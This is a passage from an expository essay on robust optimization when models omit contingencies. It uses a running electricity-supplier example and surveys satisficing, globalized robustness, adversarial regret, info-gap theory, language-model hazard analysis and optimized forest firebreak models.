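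| Simulated, ordering stock | 0.897 | 0.783 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Building data | 0.386 | 0.236 | 0.038 | 0.056 |

The actual cost should be no higher than the worst-case cost in about 90% of new cases, so lowering the worst-case cost is a real gain. But on three of the four tasks, decisions from the learned set were worse on average than those from the plain box.

The guarantee also doesn't specify which cases make up the other 10%. Chen, Zhou and Zhu describe their set as oriented to avoid directions with high losses, so the omitted cases will tend to be those that are expensive to protect against. Basak and Shapiro's investor chose which states to leave uninsured in much the same way. Recalibration sets the share of omitted cases but doesn't limit the damage in them. It also doesn't help once new cases stop resembling the records, as in the first summer when a heat wave moves all the zones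 together.

### Removing cases an expert does not believe

Human judgment can shrink a set too. Sturt (2026), in *The Value of Human Expertise*, considers a planner who wants to maximize a reward $f(x,\theta)$, where $x$ is the plan and the unknown $\theta$ lies in an uncertainty set $U$. The planner believes that even someone who knew $\theta$ could not have earned very much. For each ceiling $\eta$ on that best possible reward, the belief reduces the set to

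$$U_\eta = \{\theta \in U : \max_x f(x,\theta) \le \eta\}.$$

Ruling out favorable cases can improve a worst-case guarantee, because a case that is favorable for the best plan can be terrible for the plan the planner chose.

Sturt's example is a dispatcher who sends an emergency vehicle through a storm, when flooding may cause the maximum delay on up to three roads. Under certain conditions, the worst case for the robust route is one where the ordinary shortest route stays clear. A dispatcher who believes the flooding is bad enough to slow every route can rule that case out. In 19 of 20 random road networks, such a belief could lower the worst-case travel time. In those 19, the worst-case time without the belief was on average 1.39 times the worst-case time with the strongest belief compatible with the uncertainty set. The robust route often stayed the same over a wide range of beliefs, so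 the dispatcher could promise a faster arrival without changing the route.

Sturt's main theorem gives the largest possible gain. If finding the worst case for any given plan is a convex problem, the gain equals

$$\min_{\theta \in U} \max_x f(x,\theta) - \max_x \min_{\theta \in U} f(x,\theta).$$

The first term is the worst result for a planner who learns $\theta$ before choosing, and the second is the guarantee of the ordinary robust plan. If, in addition, the planner can blend plans freely and the reward is concave in the plan, the terms are equal and the belief is worth nothing. The belief can help in either-or decisions, such as which road to take or which products to stock. It would not help the supplier, which could use it only to rule out days when little capacity would have been enough, leaving in the set the high-demand day that determines its purchase.

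In another example, a parent company advises a store whose best past selection of products earned 21 dollars per customer. No new selection beats that in every case consistent with the sales records. But if the manager's selection was within 20% of the best possible, one new selection is certain to earn at least 10.4% more. The guaranteed gain can reach 13.7%, and if the manager's selection was not within 20% of the best, the loss is at most 2.38%.

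All of these guarantees require Sturt's starting assumption that the true $\theta$ lies in the original set. Expertise of this kind only removes cases from that set. An engineer's knowledge of a badly set relay is different, and using it would mean adding a variable to the model.

### Assumptions that others can challenge

Defenders of robust methods can accept that the problem now lies in choosing the uncertainty set, and argue that this choice is easier to inspect and correct. Suppose a manager rounds an order up to 1,100 MW because 1,000 feels tight. Nobody can tell what the extra 100 MW is for or whether it is enough. If the supplier instead writes down a range of 30 to 50 MW and a budget of 15, an engineer can object that the range ignores the data center, and the supplier can calculate what including it would cost. The supplier can also widen the range after a bad winter, as the Texas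 grid operator ERCOT revised its planning scenarios after the blackouts of February 2021. Sturt's method lets people inspect even a vague belief, because it shows what a plan guarantees at every strength of that belief.

This reply is good when the danger is a value outside the assumed range. It is fairly good when the model ignores a dependence, since a reviewer can ask why only 15 zones would peak together in a cold spell. It is much weaker when the model has no variable for the mechanism. The assumption that every contract delivers isn't written anywhere in the supplier's model, so a reviewer would have to notice the omission before disputing it.

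Learned sets also weaken the reply, because few people could say what a large one leaves out. Anyone who knows the zones can judge a range of 30 to 50 MW. But in their larger simulations, Chen, Zhou and Zhu use four sides for each uncertain outcome, which for 25 zones would mean 100 sides and 2,600 fitted numbers.

Explicit assumptions are also easy to revise downward, since someone who wants a cheaper plan can argue for narrower ranges. But they at least have to argue for it, whereas an optimizer removes an unstated margin without any discussion.

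### Language models that formulate robust problems

If a robust model is most vulnerable to what its modelers overlooked, help in writing the model could matter more than better calibration. Researchers have tested language models on parts of this work, mostly the mathematics. *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, with suitable prompts, could derive robust counterparts for simple problems and basic uncertainty sets but made errors on more complicated ones.

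In *DAOpt*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave language models historical data and checked whether the resulting plans stayed feasible on newly generated data. With plain prompting, the models often picked one scenario that looked bad and solved the problem only for that. GPT-4o's distributionally robust plans were feasible in 33% of new instances, and in 80% once the researchers supplied worked examples and a software toolbox for robust optimization. Even with that help, GPT-4o reached a valid solution on only 31% of the problems. Both models tested are now old.

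Newer models do much better at the derivations. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 64 robust linear programs. The models solved 81% to 91% of them unaided, and 88% to 97% with a short memory of lessons from earlier mistakes. The best system solved 81% of 32 problems described in ordinary language. The most capable current models would probably score higher.

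That benchmark counted an answer as correct if it led to the known optimal cost. Each problem stated its uncertainty set, so the scores measure whether a model can protect a plan against given cases, not whether it would have chosen the right cases.

### Language models that list hazards

Hazard analysis is meant to list what could go wrong, but human experts miss many hazards. Taylor (2025), in *Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models*, followed up risk analyses of 105 process plants made over 36 years. The plants had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. The analysts had predicted half of the accidents, but poor safety management let them happen. The other half involved rare types of hazard that the analysts didn't know about. To catch more of these hazards, Taylor checks new analyses against a large database of past accidents, using software that searches the case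 histories in natural language.

There is some evidence that language models can identify failure modes that human analysts miss. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that Xu found in 2025 that ChatGPT did this in case studies that included electric scooters and car seats.

Other results are less encouraging. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant part by part and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature went wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios that language models wrote were semantically valid. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a structured workflow that did better than an off-the-shelf model and saved experts time in a small manufacturing case. But the workflow's lists were less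 complete than those of experts working alone.

Any of these lists is hard to check for completeness because nobody has a full list of hazards. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy against analyses that experts had built. Agreement with an expert's list can't show whether a model finds hazards the expert missed, and a scoring rule that counts only matches would count those hazards as errors.

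Comparison with past events has a similar drawback. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) scores scenarios by their similarity to incidents in a voluntary reporting system. The paper acknowledges that a plausible scenario can be unlike any reported incident, and that the reports underrepresent catastrophic events. *HARNESS* (2025), a system for high-risk US Department of Energy work sites, used GPT-4 as the judge, which gave 20 risk reports an average of 3 out of 5 for completeness because they missed some facility-specific risks. But a judge that reads only the report and the work plan can miss the same risks as the model that wrote the report.

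*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses "completeness by construction". The tool has a language model list the system's controllers and the actions each can take. For each action, it then creates four slots, one for each of four ways the action could be unsafe. The model must fill every slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a combination. But if the supplier's list of controllers omits the relay, the tool creates no slots for it and still treats the analysis as complete. With models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, and these counts don't show how many it missed.

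Taylor's comparison of human-led analyses with accidents that later happened avoids these problems, but it took decades, and none of these evaluations of language models includes a similar comparison.

If a model did list the relay fault, the supplier could handle it with the methods it already has. It would add a variable for delivered capacity, allow for a loss of up to 200 MW on top of its demand budget of 15, and find that it needs 1,350 MW instead of 1,150. It would then have to decide whether this fault, out of all those on the list, justifies 17% more capacity.

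## Methods that limit the damage outside the set

However carefully the supplier chooses its uncertainty set, some days will fall outside it, and an ordinary robust plan has no guarantee for those days. Three methods extend the guarantee by limiting how quickly the plan's results get worse as the inputs move away from what the planner expected, though they don't keep the plan fully working everywhere.

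### Limiting how fast a shortage can grow

Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, separate the normal range of the inputs, where every constraint must hold, from the wider set of physically possible values. In their example of a communication network, it would cost too much to carry an exceptional event's traffic with the usual short delays, but losing some of it would also be bad. A sensible design therefore keeps delays short under normal traffic and lets them grow in a controlled way during the event.

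Let $f(x,d)$ be the amount by which plan $x$ violates a constraint when the inputs are $d$, and let $U$ be the normal range. The globalized robust counterpart, as later work calls it, requires

$$f(x,d) \le k \cdot \text{dist}(d,U) \quad \text{for every physically possible } d.$$

The constraint must still hold inside $U$, where the distance is zero, and outside $U$ it can be violated by at most $k$ times the distance. With $k = 0$ the plan has to withstand everything physically possible, and a very large $k$ gives essentially the ordinary robust counterpart.

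Suppose the supplier uses its budget of 15 as the normal range. It measures a day's distance from the set as the total MW by which the zones' demands would have to change to bring the day into the set. If it buys 1,150 MW, each MW of distance adds at most 1 MW of shortage, so the plan already satisfies the requirement with $k = 1$. If demand has no upper limit, no fixed capacity can satisfy the requirement with a smaller $k$, because each MW of demand beyond capacity adds a MW of shortage.

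The method therefore changes the plan only if the supplier has an option whose effect grows with the deviation. Suppose some factories agree, for a fee, to cut their consumption by half the amount by which total demand exceeds 1,150 MW. With a limit of $k = 1/2$, the supplier must buy this option. The cold spell that raises demand to 50 MW in each of the 25 zones then causes a shortage of 50 MW instead of 100 MW.

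The supplier also has to choose how to measure distance. If it adds up the changes in all the zones, the cold spell is 100 MW from the set. If it uses only the largest change in any zone, the distance is 4 MW, because lowering every zone from 50 to 46 MW brings the day into the set. A supplier worried about common causes can use the second measure. Under that measure, a day when all the zones move together is close to the set, so the permitted shortage is small unless $k$ is large.

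Two of the method's developers later applied it to an antenna with 16 transmitters. The nominal design sent 99.99% of its energy in the desired directions, but random errors of 0.01% in signal strength cut this to 8%. An ordinary robust design allowed for errors of 1% in the transmitters' positions. It was about 300,000 times less sensitive to errors in signal strength than the nominal design, even though it ignored signal strength. But when the strength errors reached 3%, it sent only 46% of its energy in the desired directions. A globalized design with a limit on this sensitivity sent 66% under the same errors, but only 70% without any errors, compared with 84% for the ordinary robust design. The designers could set this limit only because their model included signal strength.

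*Globalized Robust Optimization for Nonlinear Uncertain Inequalities* extends the method to nonlinear constraints. The extended method limits constraint violations over a second, larger uncertainty set, so the planner has to choose two sets.

### Fixing the cost and minimizing fragility

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, start from a cost that the planner finds acceptable. Write $\tau$ for this target, $\hat P$ for the distribution of past records and $W$ for the Wasserstein distance. The planner solves

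$$\text{minimize } k \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_P[\ell(x,\xi)] \le \tau + k\,W(P,\hat P) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ on the support}.$$

The plan's fragility, $k$, is the most its expected cost can exceed the target $\tau$ per unit of distance between the true distribution and the records. The planner doesn't have to choose the size of an ambiguity set. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2021) shows that, for every distance $r$, the probability that the true expected cost exceeds $\tau + kr$ is at most the probability that the true distribution lies further than $r$ from the records. The paper also notes that with a single forecast in place of a sample, the method is a special case of the globalized robust counterpart.

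Suppose the supplier has only its forecast of 1,000 MW, knows that demand cannot exceed 1,250 MW, and pays $10c$ for each MW it fails to deliver. It will accept a cost of up to $1{,}150c$ if the forecast is right, so it buys 1,150 MW. Buying more would exceed this target, and buying less would raise the cost of a day with 1,250 MW of demand. On such a day, it pays $1{,}150c$ for capacity and $1{,}000c$ for the 100 MW shortage. The total is $1{,}000c$ over the target when demand is 250 MW above the forecast, so the supplier's fragility is $4c$ per MW.

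In this problem the optimizer spends the entire cost allowance on margin. The margin-consumption argument assumes that the objective does not reward margin, but here extra capacity lowers the fragility until it reaches zero. If better forecasts show that no zone can deviate by more than 4 MW, demand cannot exceed 1,100 MW, and a plan with 1,100 MW already has zero fragility. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) gives a general version of this result for a related method: once the target is as high as the best achievable worst-case cost, the lowest possible fragility is zero. The supplier could still afford another 50 MW, but buying it would not improve the objective.

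Long and colleagues tested satisficing on portfolio selection and a network inventory problem, and it improved results on new data by several measures. They present it as a remedy for plans that fit past data too closely, which is a different problem from an event missing from the model.

### Why the older guarantees can be empty

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, argue that robust methods suit older forecasts such as sample averages, which come with a statistical bound on their error that the planner can use as the size of the set. Machine-learning forecasts are often accurate but have no useful bound, because the only provable limit on their error may be many times the typical error.

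A robust planner then has two poor options. A set large enough to satisfy the proven limit gives a bound on the loss that is too high to be of much use. A set based on typical errors gives a useful bound, but the guarantee no longer holds if the error is larger. In one example, a company chooses the site of a hub, and customers' frustration grows with the square of their distance from it. If the planner allows for a small Wasserstein error in the distribution of customers, the lowest worst-case frustration that any site can achieve still grows with the size of the region where customers might live, and it is infinite if the region is unbounded.

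Regret methods are designed to be less pessimistic. They compare the cost of each plan with that of the best plan in hindsight and minimize the largest difference. The resulting plan can give less protection than one that ignores uncertainty. Suppose each missing MW costs the supplier only $1.5c$ and total demand can be anywhere from 750 to 1,250 MW. The nominal plan of 1,000 MW has a regret of $250c$ if demand is 750 MW, because the supplier bought 250 MW it didn't need, and a regret of $125c$ if demand is 1,250 MW. The regret method lowers the purchase to 917 MW, where both regrets are $167c$. This plan costs more than the nominal plan when the forecast is right ($1{,}042c$ against $1{,}000c$) and when demand is highest ($1{,}417c$ against $1{,}375c$). It does better only when demand is low. If each missing MW cost $10c$, the regret plan would buy 1,200 MW, so whether the method reduces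 protection depends on the costs.

Kurtz and van Parys also prove that satisficing is often robust optimization in another form. At least one optimal satisficing plan is also an ordinary robust plan for a set of some size if plans can be blended freely, cost is convex in the plan and concave in the uncertain inputs, and some further technical conditions hold.

The proof uses a geometric idea. A plan's worst-case cost is a curve that rises with the size of the error. The satisficing guarantee is a straight line that starts at the target and never falls below the curve, and the satisficing plan is the one that allows the flattest line. In the simplest case, the line and curve touch at a single error size. If another plan had a lower worst-case cost at that size, blending in a little of it would lower the curve there and allow a flatter line. The satisficing plan must therefore be the best robust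 plan for that error size.

The result can fail when plans cannot be blended. In one of their examples, the only three plans have worst-case costs of $2\gamma$, $1+\gamma$ and about $0.5 + 1.77\gamma$ at error size $\gamma$. With a target of 0.5, satisficing picks the third plan, although at every error size one of the others has a lower worst-case cost.

The supplier's satisficing plan of 1,150 MW is also the robust plan for demand up to 1,150 MW, even though the supplier's cost function doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Satisficing often leads to a plan that robust optimization could have produced, rather than to a new kind of protection. It can still be useful because it lets the planner choose the size of the set through a budget, which is often easier than predicting the largest error, and because it bounds the cost beyond the set.

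### Staying close to the best robust plan at every error size

The alternative that Kurtz and van Parys propose compares a plan with the robust plan the planner would have chosen if the size of the error had been known. If $P_\gamma$ contains all inputs within distance $\gamma$ of the forecast, the adversarial regret of plan $x$ is

$$A(x,\gamma) = \max_{p \in P_\gamma} \ell(x,p) - \min_{x'} \max_{p \in P_\gamma} \ell(x',p).$$

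Globalized adversarial regret optimization looks for the plan with the smallest $\lambda$ such that

$$A(x,\gamma) \le \lambda\,\phi(\gamma) \quad \text{for every error size } \gamma \text{ in a chosen interval}.$$

The planner chooses the function $\phi$. If $\phi$ is constant, $\lambda$ limits the gap as an amount of money. If $\phi$ equals the best robust cost at each error size, $\lambda$ limits the gap as a percentage of that cost.

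If each missing MW costs $10c$, demand can reach 1,250 MW and $\phi$ is constant, the supplier buys 1,225 MW for $1{,}225c$. If the forecast is right, the best robust plan would have cost $1{,}000c$, so the gap is $225c$. If demand reaches 1,250 MW, the shortage adds $250c$, and the total is again $225c$ more than the best robust plan for that error. The plan with 1,150 MW has a smaller gap when the forecast is right, but a gap of $900c$ at the highest demand. At the lower price of $1.5c$ per missing MW, the supplier buys 1,083 MW under this method, compared with 917 MW under the regret method.

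An ordinary robust plan limits the worst-case loss only for errors up to the size the planner chose. Limiting the loss at many error sizes at once also suits some safety-critical work. Kurtz and van Parys point out that NASA encourages its engineers to report the probability of exceeding each level of loss instead of a single figure.

The guarantee covers only the interval of error sizes that the planner specifies. If the supplier removes the 1,250 MW limit, no finite $\lambda$ works with a constant $\phi$, because the gap between any fixed plan and the best robust plan keeps growing. The planner can let $\phi$ grow too, but this weakens the guarantee for large errors. The paper does not claim that $\lambda$ will be small. So far, the method covers only uncertainty in the objective, so the supplier has to put a price on shortages instead of forbidding them.

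### Good plans from sets that contain no data

Kurtz and van Parys compared the methods on a purchasing problem known as the minimum knapsack. A buyer with uncertain unit costs chooses how much of each of 50 items to order, up to 100 units each, and must reach a required total weight at the lowest cost. They combined five versions of the problem with five data sets, each with 5,000 random lists of costs. They used 80% of each data set to build the plans and the rest to test them.

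The tests of ordinary robust optimization used ellipsoids of different sizes centered on the average costs. With normally distributed costs, the best trade-offs between average and worst cost came from ellipsoids whose size parameter was at most 12% of the value needed to contain 99% of the training data. These ellipsoids contained no training points or test cases, so the guarantees of the best-performing plans did not cover any of the costs in the data.

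This is less strange than it sounds. The size parameter limits a sum of 50 squared deviations, one for each independent direction in which the costs vary, measured in standard deviations. The sum averages about 50, so almost every real list of costs is far from the center. An ellipsoid with a limit of 9 is nearly certain to be empty, but it still changes the plan, because the robust problem amounts to minimizing

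$$\text{average cost} + \sqrt{\gamma} \times \text{standard deviation of cost}.$$

Even a small $\gamma$ leads the buyer to spread the order over more items, and the spreading helps in cases far outside the set.

The supplier's budget of 15 can work in the same way. Suppose each zone independently draws either 30 or 50 MW, with equal probability. All 25 zones are at an extreme every day, so no day lies in a set that allows at most 15 extremes. Yet the plan with 1,150 MW falls short on only about 0.05% of days, because high and low demands offset each other. Ramachandra and colleagues prove that, for independent inputs with equal variance, if the budget grows in proportion to the square root of the number of inputs, the probability that a day lies in the set falls exponentially toward zero. The probability guarantee still holds for a linear constraint, but they warn that it can fail for other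 functions. For example, if the supplier paid a fee for every MW by which any zone deviated from its forecast, up or down, a budget of 15 would lead it to expect at most 150 MW of deviations, but it would pay for 250 MW every day.

An uncertainty set can therefore work by making the plan less sensitive, so it should not be read as a list of expected events. Its success depends on which sensitivities it reduces. This weakens the objection that a set is useless if it omits what actually happens. It also weakens the argument for uncertainty sets that others can inspect and challenge them, since an engineer could not judge by looking whether an ellipsoid that contained no real day was wide enough.

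With normally distributed costs, adversarial regret gave a better trade-off between average and worst cost than the other methods for most settings. Satisficing came close, but its results depended heavily on the target. When costs were occasionally extreme, some settings of adversarial regret had higher worst-case costs than most of its competitors. The test cases in all these comparisons came from the same source as the training data, so they show how the methods handle ordinary variation, including cases far outside a small set, but not how they handle an unmodeled contingency.

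### Info-gap theory and the neighborhood of an estimate

Info-gap decision theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, also starts from an acceptable result. It asks how wrong the estimate can be before a plan might miss the target $\tau$:

$$r(x) = \max\{\,r : \ell(x,u) \le \tau \text{ for every } u \text{ within distance } r \text{ of the estimate}\,\}.$$

The recommended plan is the one with the largest $r(x)$. *Tough enough?* quotes Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dasco, who in 2011 described this goal as "maximizing the robustness to uncertainty of a satisfactory outcome" and recommended it when probabilities are unknown or imprecise.

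This is close to robust optimization in reverse. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that one can rewrite a classical robust problem as a search for the largest uncertainty set that a given target allows. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses two versions of satisficing, one that minimizes fragility and one that maximizes the radius of the uncertainty set the target allows. For the supplier with a target of $1{,}150c$, both lead to 1,150 MW. If the target were $1{,}000c$, the radius would be zero, because the supplier's plan would tolerate no error in the forecast.

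The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, a longtime critic of the theory, argues in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* that it is a simple case of Abraham Wald's worst-case rule from the 1940s, and identical to an established measure called the radius of stability. His more damaging objection is that the analysis is local. It expands outward from the estimate and stops at the first failure, so what happens further away doesn't affect how plans are ranked. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), he calls this neglected region a "No Man's Land".

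Suppose contract A provides 1,150 MW. Contract B provides 1,140 MW and includes a backup plant that starts when demand reaches 1,145 MW and raises the total to 1,250 MW. If the target is no shortage, A has a radius of 150 MW and B has a radius of 140 MW, so A ranks higher under the theory. But A falls short whenever demand exceeds 1,150 MW, while for demand up to 1,250 MW, B falls short only between 1,140 and 1,145 MW, and then by less than 5 MW.

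Sniedovich's objection is strongest when the estimate is poor and the truth may be far from it, which is the situation for which supporters recommend the theory. If the estimate is good and errors are usually small, a local analysis is reasonable. Minimizing fragility avoids the mistake of looking only near the estimate, since it accounts for all demands up to 1,250 MW. If we measure the shortage per MW of forecast error, contract A has a fragility of 0.4 and contract B about 0.03. However, the forecast error is still measured from the estimate.

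Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether such rules seem plausible only because people implicitly rely on probabilities. Preferring a plan that tolerates an error of 150 MW to one that tolerates 140 MW makes most sense if larger errors are less likely. A planner who believes that has already made a probability judgment, although the rule is meant for situations where such judgments are unavailable.

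### Testing the methods on the three kinds of omission

The table shows the spare capacity or shortage, in MW, under the supplier's plans when demand goes beyond the assumed range, when an ignored dependence links the zones, and when a mechanism is missing from the model.

| Plan | All 25 zones draw 60 MW | All 25 zones draw 50 MW | Plants supplying 200 MW disconnect, demand as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
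| Budget of 15, or satisficing with a target of $1{,}150c$ (1,150 MW) | 350 short | 100 short | 50 short |
| Globalized counterpart with $k = 1/2$ (1,150 MW and factory cuts) | 175 short | 50 short | 50 short |
| Adversarial regret (1,225 MW) | 275 short | 25 short | 25 spare |

The globalized counterpart works best when demand exceeds the range. At 60 MW per zone, demand is 350 MW from the set and the shortage is 175 MW, half that distance, which meets the guarantee. The satisficing and adversarial regret plans rest on the assumption that demand could not exceed 1,250 MW, so they have no guarantee for this day.

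These methods can also limit the damage when the model ignores dependence between demands. A day when all the zones peak together is one combination of demands, so its distance from the set can be measured and the guarantee covers it. The guarantee doesn't require an estimate of how likely that combination is, but a poorly chosen distance measure can make the permitted loss very large.

When the plants disconnect, demand is as forecast, so its distance from the set is zero. The globalized guarantee then permits no shortage, yet the supplier is 50 MW short. The distance depends only on the model's inputs, so the method treats an event that changes none of them as normal. The adversarial regret plan has spare capacity only because demand is hard to predict. If forecasts improved until total demand could not exceed 1,100 MW, the same method would buy 1,090 MW, and the fault would leave the supplier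 110 MW short.

After the relay fault, the factory contract halves the shortage to 25 MW if the factories cut consumption in response to any shortage, but does nothing if they cut it only when demand exceeds 1,150 MW. The two versions are identical in the supplier's model, as the firm and interruptible contracts are, so the optimizer will choose whichever is cheaper.

The supplier can improve on this by adding one input for the amount of capacity that arrives. It doesn't have to list relay faults, fires and strikes separately, because each lowers that amount. A limit on the shortage per MW of lost capacity would then favor the factory contract that responds to any shortage. This covers causes nobody has thought of, provided they reduce total capacity. It still doesn't cover the failure of the only line into zone 12.

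### When the list of possible states is incomplete

Economists have studied decision makers who don't know everything that could happen. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) build the possible states of the world from the available actions and their known outcomes. Each state specifies the outcome of every action. An electricity supplier choosing between two contracts, either of which could lead to enough electricity or a shortage, faces $2^2 = 4$ states. If the supplier discovers a third possible outcome, such as damage to customers' equipment, there are $3^2 = 9$.

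Here the list of possibilities grows, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating removes possibilities as evidence comes in. The planner therefore has to assign probability to the new states. Under Karni and Vierø's axioms, the planner takes it from the old states in proportion, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the supplier gives the five new states a total probability of 10%, each of the four old states loses a tenth of its probability. The theory does not determine the 10%. The rule is most reasonable when the discovery reveals nothing about the old states, but a supplier that learns of a faulty relay might also become more worried about other equipment made by the same firm.

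*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) models people who suspect that their list of outcomes is incomplete by adding an outcome that amounts to "none of the above". The value of a plan is then the expected utility of its known outcomes, plus the probability of an unknown outcome multiplied by a utility that expresses the person's attitude to the unknown. A contamination set also reserves some probability for unexpected behavior, but confines it to outcomes already in the model.

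Under the theory, a decision maker who dreads the unknown should be willing to pay more for a plan that is less exposed to it. The supplier might pay more for plants with a long operating record than for plants that depend on new control software, because it expects the software to have more faults that nobody has listed. If it considers both kinds of plant equally exposed, the extra term is the same for each and doesn't affect the choice.

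Plant operators can use past accidents to estimate the risk from hazards missing from their models. Taylor's follow-up of 105 process plants implies roughly 41 major accidents from unforeseen hazards in 36 years, which gives the operator of a similar plant a starting estimate. The operator cannot infer from it whether the next accident will call for spare capacity, a second line or a thicker wall.

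## Theoretical models in which protection against one hazard increases exposure to another

An operator who doesn't know what kind of accident will come next has to divide limited money among several kinds of protection. The supplier hasn't faced this problem because every robust plan in its tables added capacity to the nominal plan, and so did at least as well under every event. But a planner can also gain robustness by rearranging a fixed amount of protection, in which case strengthening one place weakens another.

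Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. The same system can therefore be robust to one set and fragile to another. They call such systems "robust yet fragile".

### A forest planted for expected sparks

Carlson and Doyle's late-1990s paper *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates the idea with a model forest, a 32-by-32 grid in which each site holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The yield is the average share of sites that still hold a tree after the fire.

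If a forester plants trees at random on a large grid, the yield rises with the number of trees until they fill about 59% of the sites. Beyond that point, many of the trees join into one connected cluster that a single spark can burn down, so planting more trees lowers the yield.

Carlson and Doyle's algorithm starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, always on the site that gives the highest expected yield. It calculates expected yield using the probability of a spark at each site, and in their example nearly all sparks land near the upper left corner. The resulting forest has compact patches of trees separated by lines of empty sites, which act as firebreaks, and its yield is above 0.9.

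Every firebreak takes up sites that could hold trees, so it is worth having only if it saves more trees than it displaces. The optimizer therefore puts many firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large patches undivided where sparks are rare. Large fires remain possible, but they seldom happen. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best patch area at each location $r$ of a two-dimensional forest:

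$$s(r) = \left[\frac{k}{p(r)}\right]^{2/3},$$

where $p(r)$ is the density of sparks and $k$ depends on the cost of firebreaks. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the patches are 100 times larger.

Suppose sparks are 1,000 times more common in the western half of a forest than in the eastern half. The optimal design could then have 500 western patches, each covering 0.1% of the forest, and five eastern patches of 10% each. An average fire would burn 0.11% of the forest. With the same total length of firebreak, equal patches would each cover 0.33% of the forest, and every fire would burn that much, so optimization cuts the expected loss by two thirds. But if the climate changes and sparks become equally likely everywhere, the average loss in the optimized forest rises to 5.1%, which is 15 times the loss with equal patches.

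Carlson and Doyle report the same kind of sensitivity. When sparks fall uniformly on a forest designed for a concentrated distribution, a fire's probability is proportional to its size. The design is also sensitive to small flaws, since one stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. A forester can guard against such flaws by planting fewer trees than the optimal number, but this reduces the yield.

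A design that is sensitive to change can still outperform an unplanned one. Small changes hardly affect a randomly planted forest, and it doesn't matter where the sparks fall, but its best yield is only about 0.59. The optimized forest with two halves loses far less than the random forest even after the sparks move, though the move makes it worse than a forest planned with equal patches.

### Giving up some yield to avoid the largest fires

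Newman and colleagues object to maximizing yield even when the forester knows exactly where sparks tend to fall. In the optimized forest, the probability of a fire larger than $s$ falls roughly as $s^{-3/2}$, so a fire larger than $10s$ is only about 32 times less likely than one larger than $s$. A forester who would be ruined by losing most of the trees should therefore not maximize yield.

They therefore replaced yield with a utility function that penalizes large losses more than proportionally,

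$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the share of the forest that burns. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the original problem, and lower values make the forester more averse to risk. If $\alpha$ is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad.

On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield was 0.904 for the original design, 0.900 with $\alpha = -3$ and 0.888 with $\alpha = -5$. The risk-averse designs eliminated fires that burn everything and made other large fires much rarer. With $\alpha = -5$, the paper's formula implies that, relative to small fires, fires burning half the forest become about 13 times rarer and fires burning 80% about 900 times rarer. Newman and colleagues note that the loss of yield could be larger in other models or with more expensive firebreaks.

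In all these results, the sparks come from the distribution that the forester planned for. The paper only conjectures that risk-averse designs would also cope better with misplaced sparks and gaps in firebreaks, because their largest patches are smaller. It therefore shows that a planner can avoid known disasters while giving up little, much as a limit on conditional value-at-risk can, but it does not test protection against unmodeled contingencies.

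The forest with two halves allows a simple check of the conjecture about sparks. The table shows the share of the forest burned under four designs with the same total length of firebreak, with the number of patches treated as continuous. The distributionally robust design uses a contamination set, which allows a 1% chance that the assumed spark distribution is completely wrong. The robust design minimizes the largest fire that any spark could cause.

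| Design | Average fire, sparks as expected | Average fire, sparks equally likely everywhere | Largest fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected yield | 0.11% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Risk-averse, $\alpha = -5$ | 0.11% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Distributionally robust, 1% contamination | 0.13% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Robust (equal patches) | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

Risk aversion helps only a little when the sparks move, because it still relies on the assumption that eastern sparks are very rare. The contamination set relaxes that assumption and removes about three quarters of the loss, while raising the expected loss by only 0.02 percentage points.

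Robust methods clearly succeed here, but only because the model has a variable for where the spark lands. None of the designs has a variable for wind that carries burning debris across a firebreak. If the wind carries every fire into one neighboring patch of the same size, all the losses in the table double and the ranking stays the same. If it carries the fire across every firebreak, all four forests burn down.

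### Many foresters instead of one

Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, tested simulated forests against lightning in unexpected places. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 sites into equal square plots, each with an owner who maximized the plot's yield minus the cost of planting. The number of owners ranged from one, which is Carlson and Doyle's case, to 16,384, one for each site. The owners planned for lightning that was most likely in the upper left corner. The researchers then moved the center of the lightning distribution to random locations, 30 to 80 times for each forest, and averaged the results.

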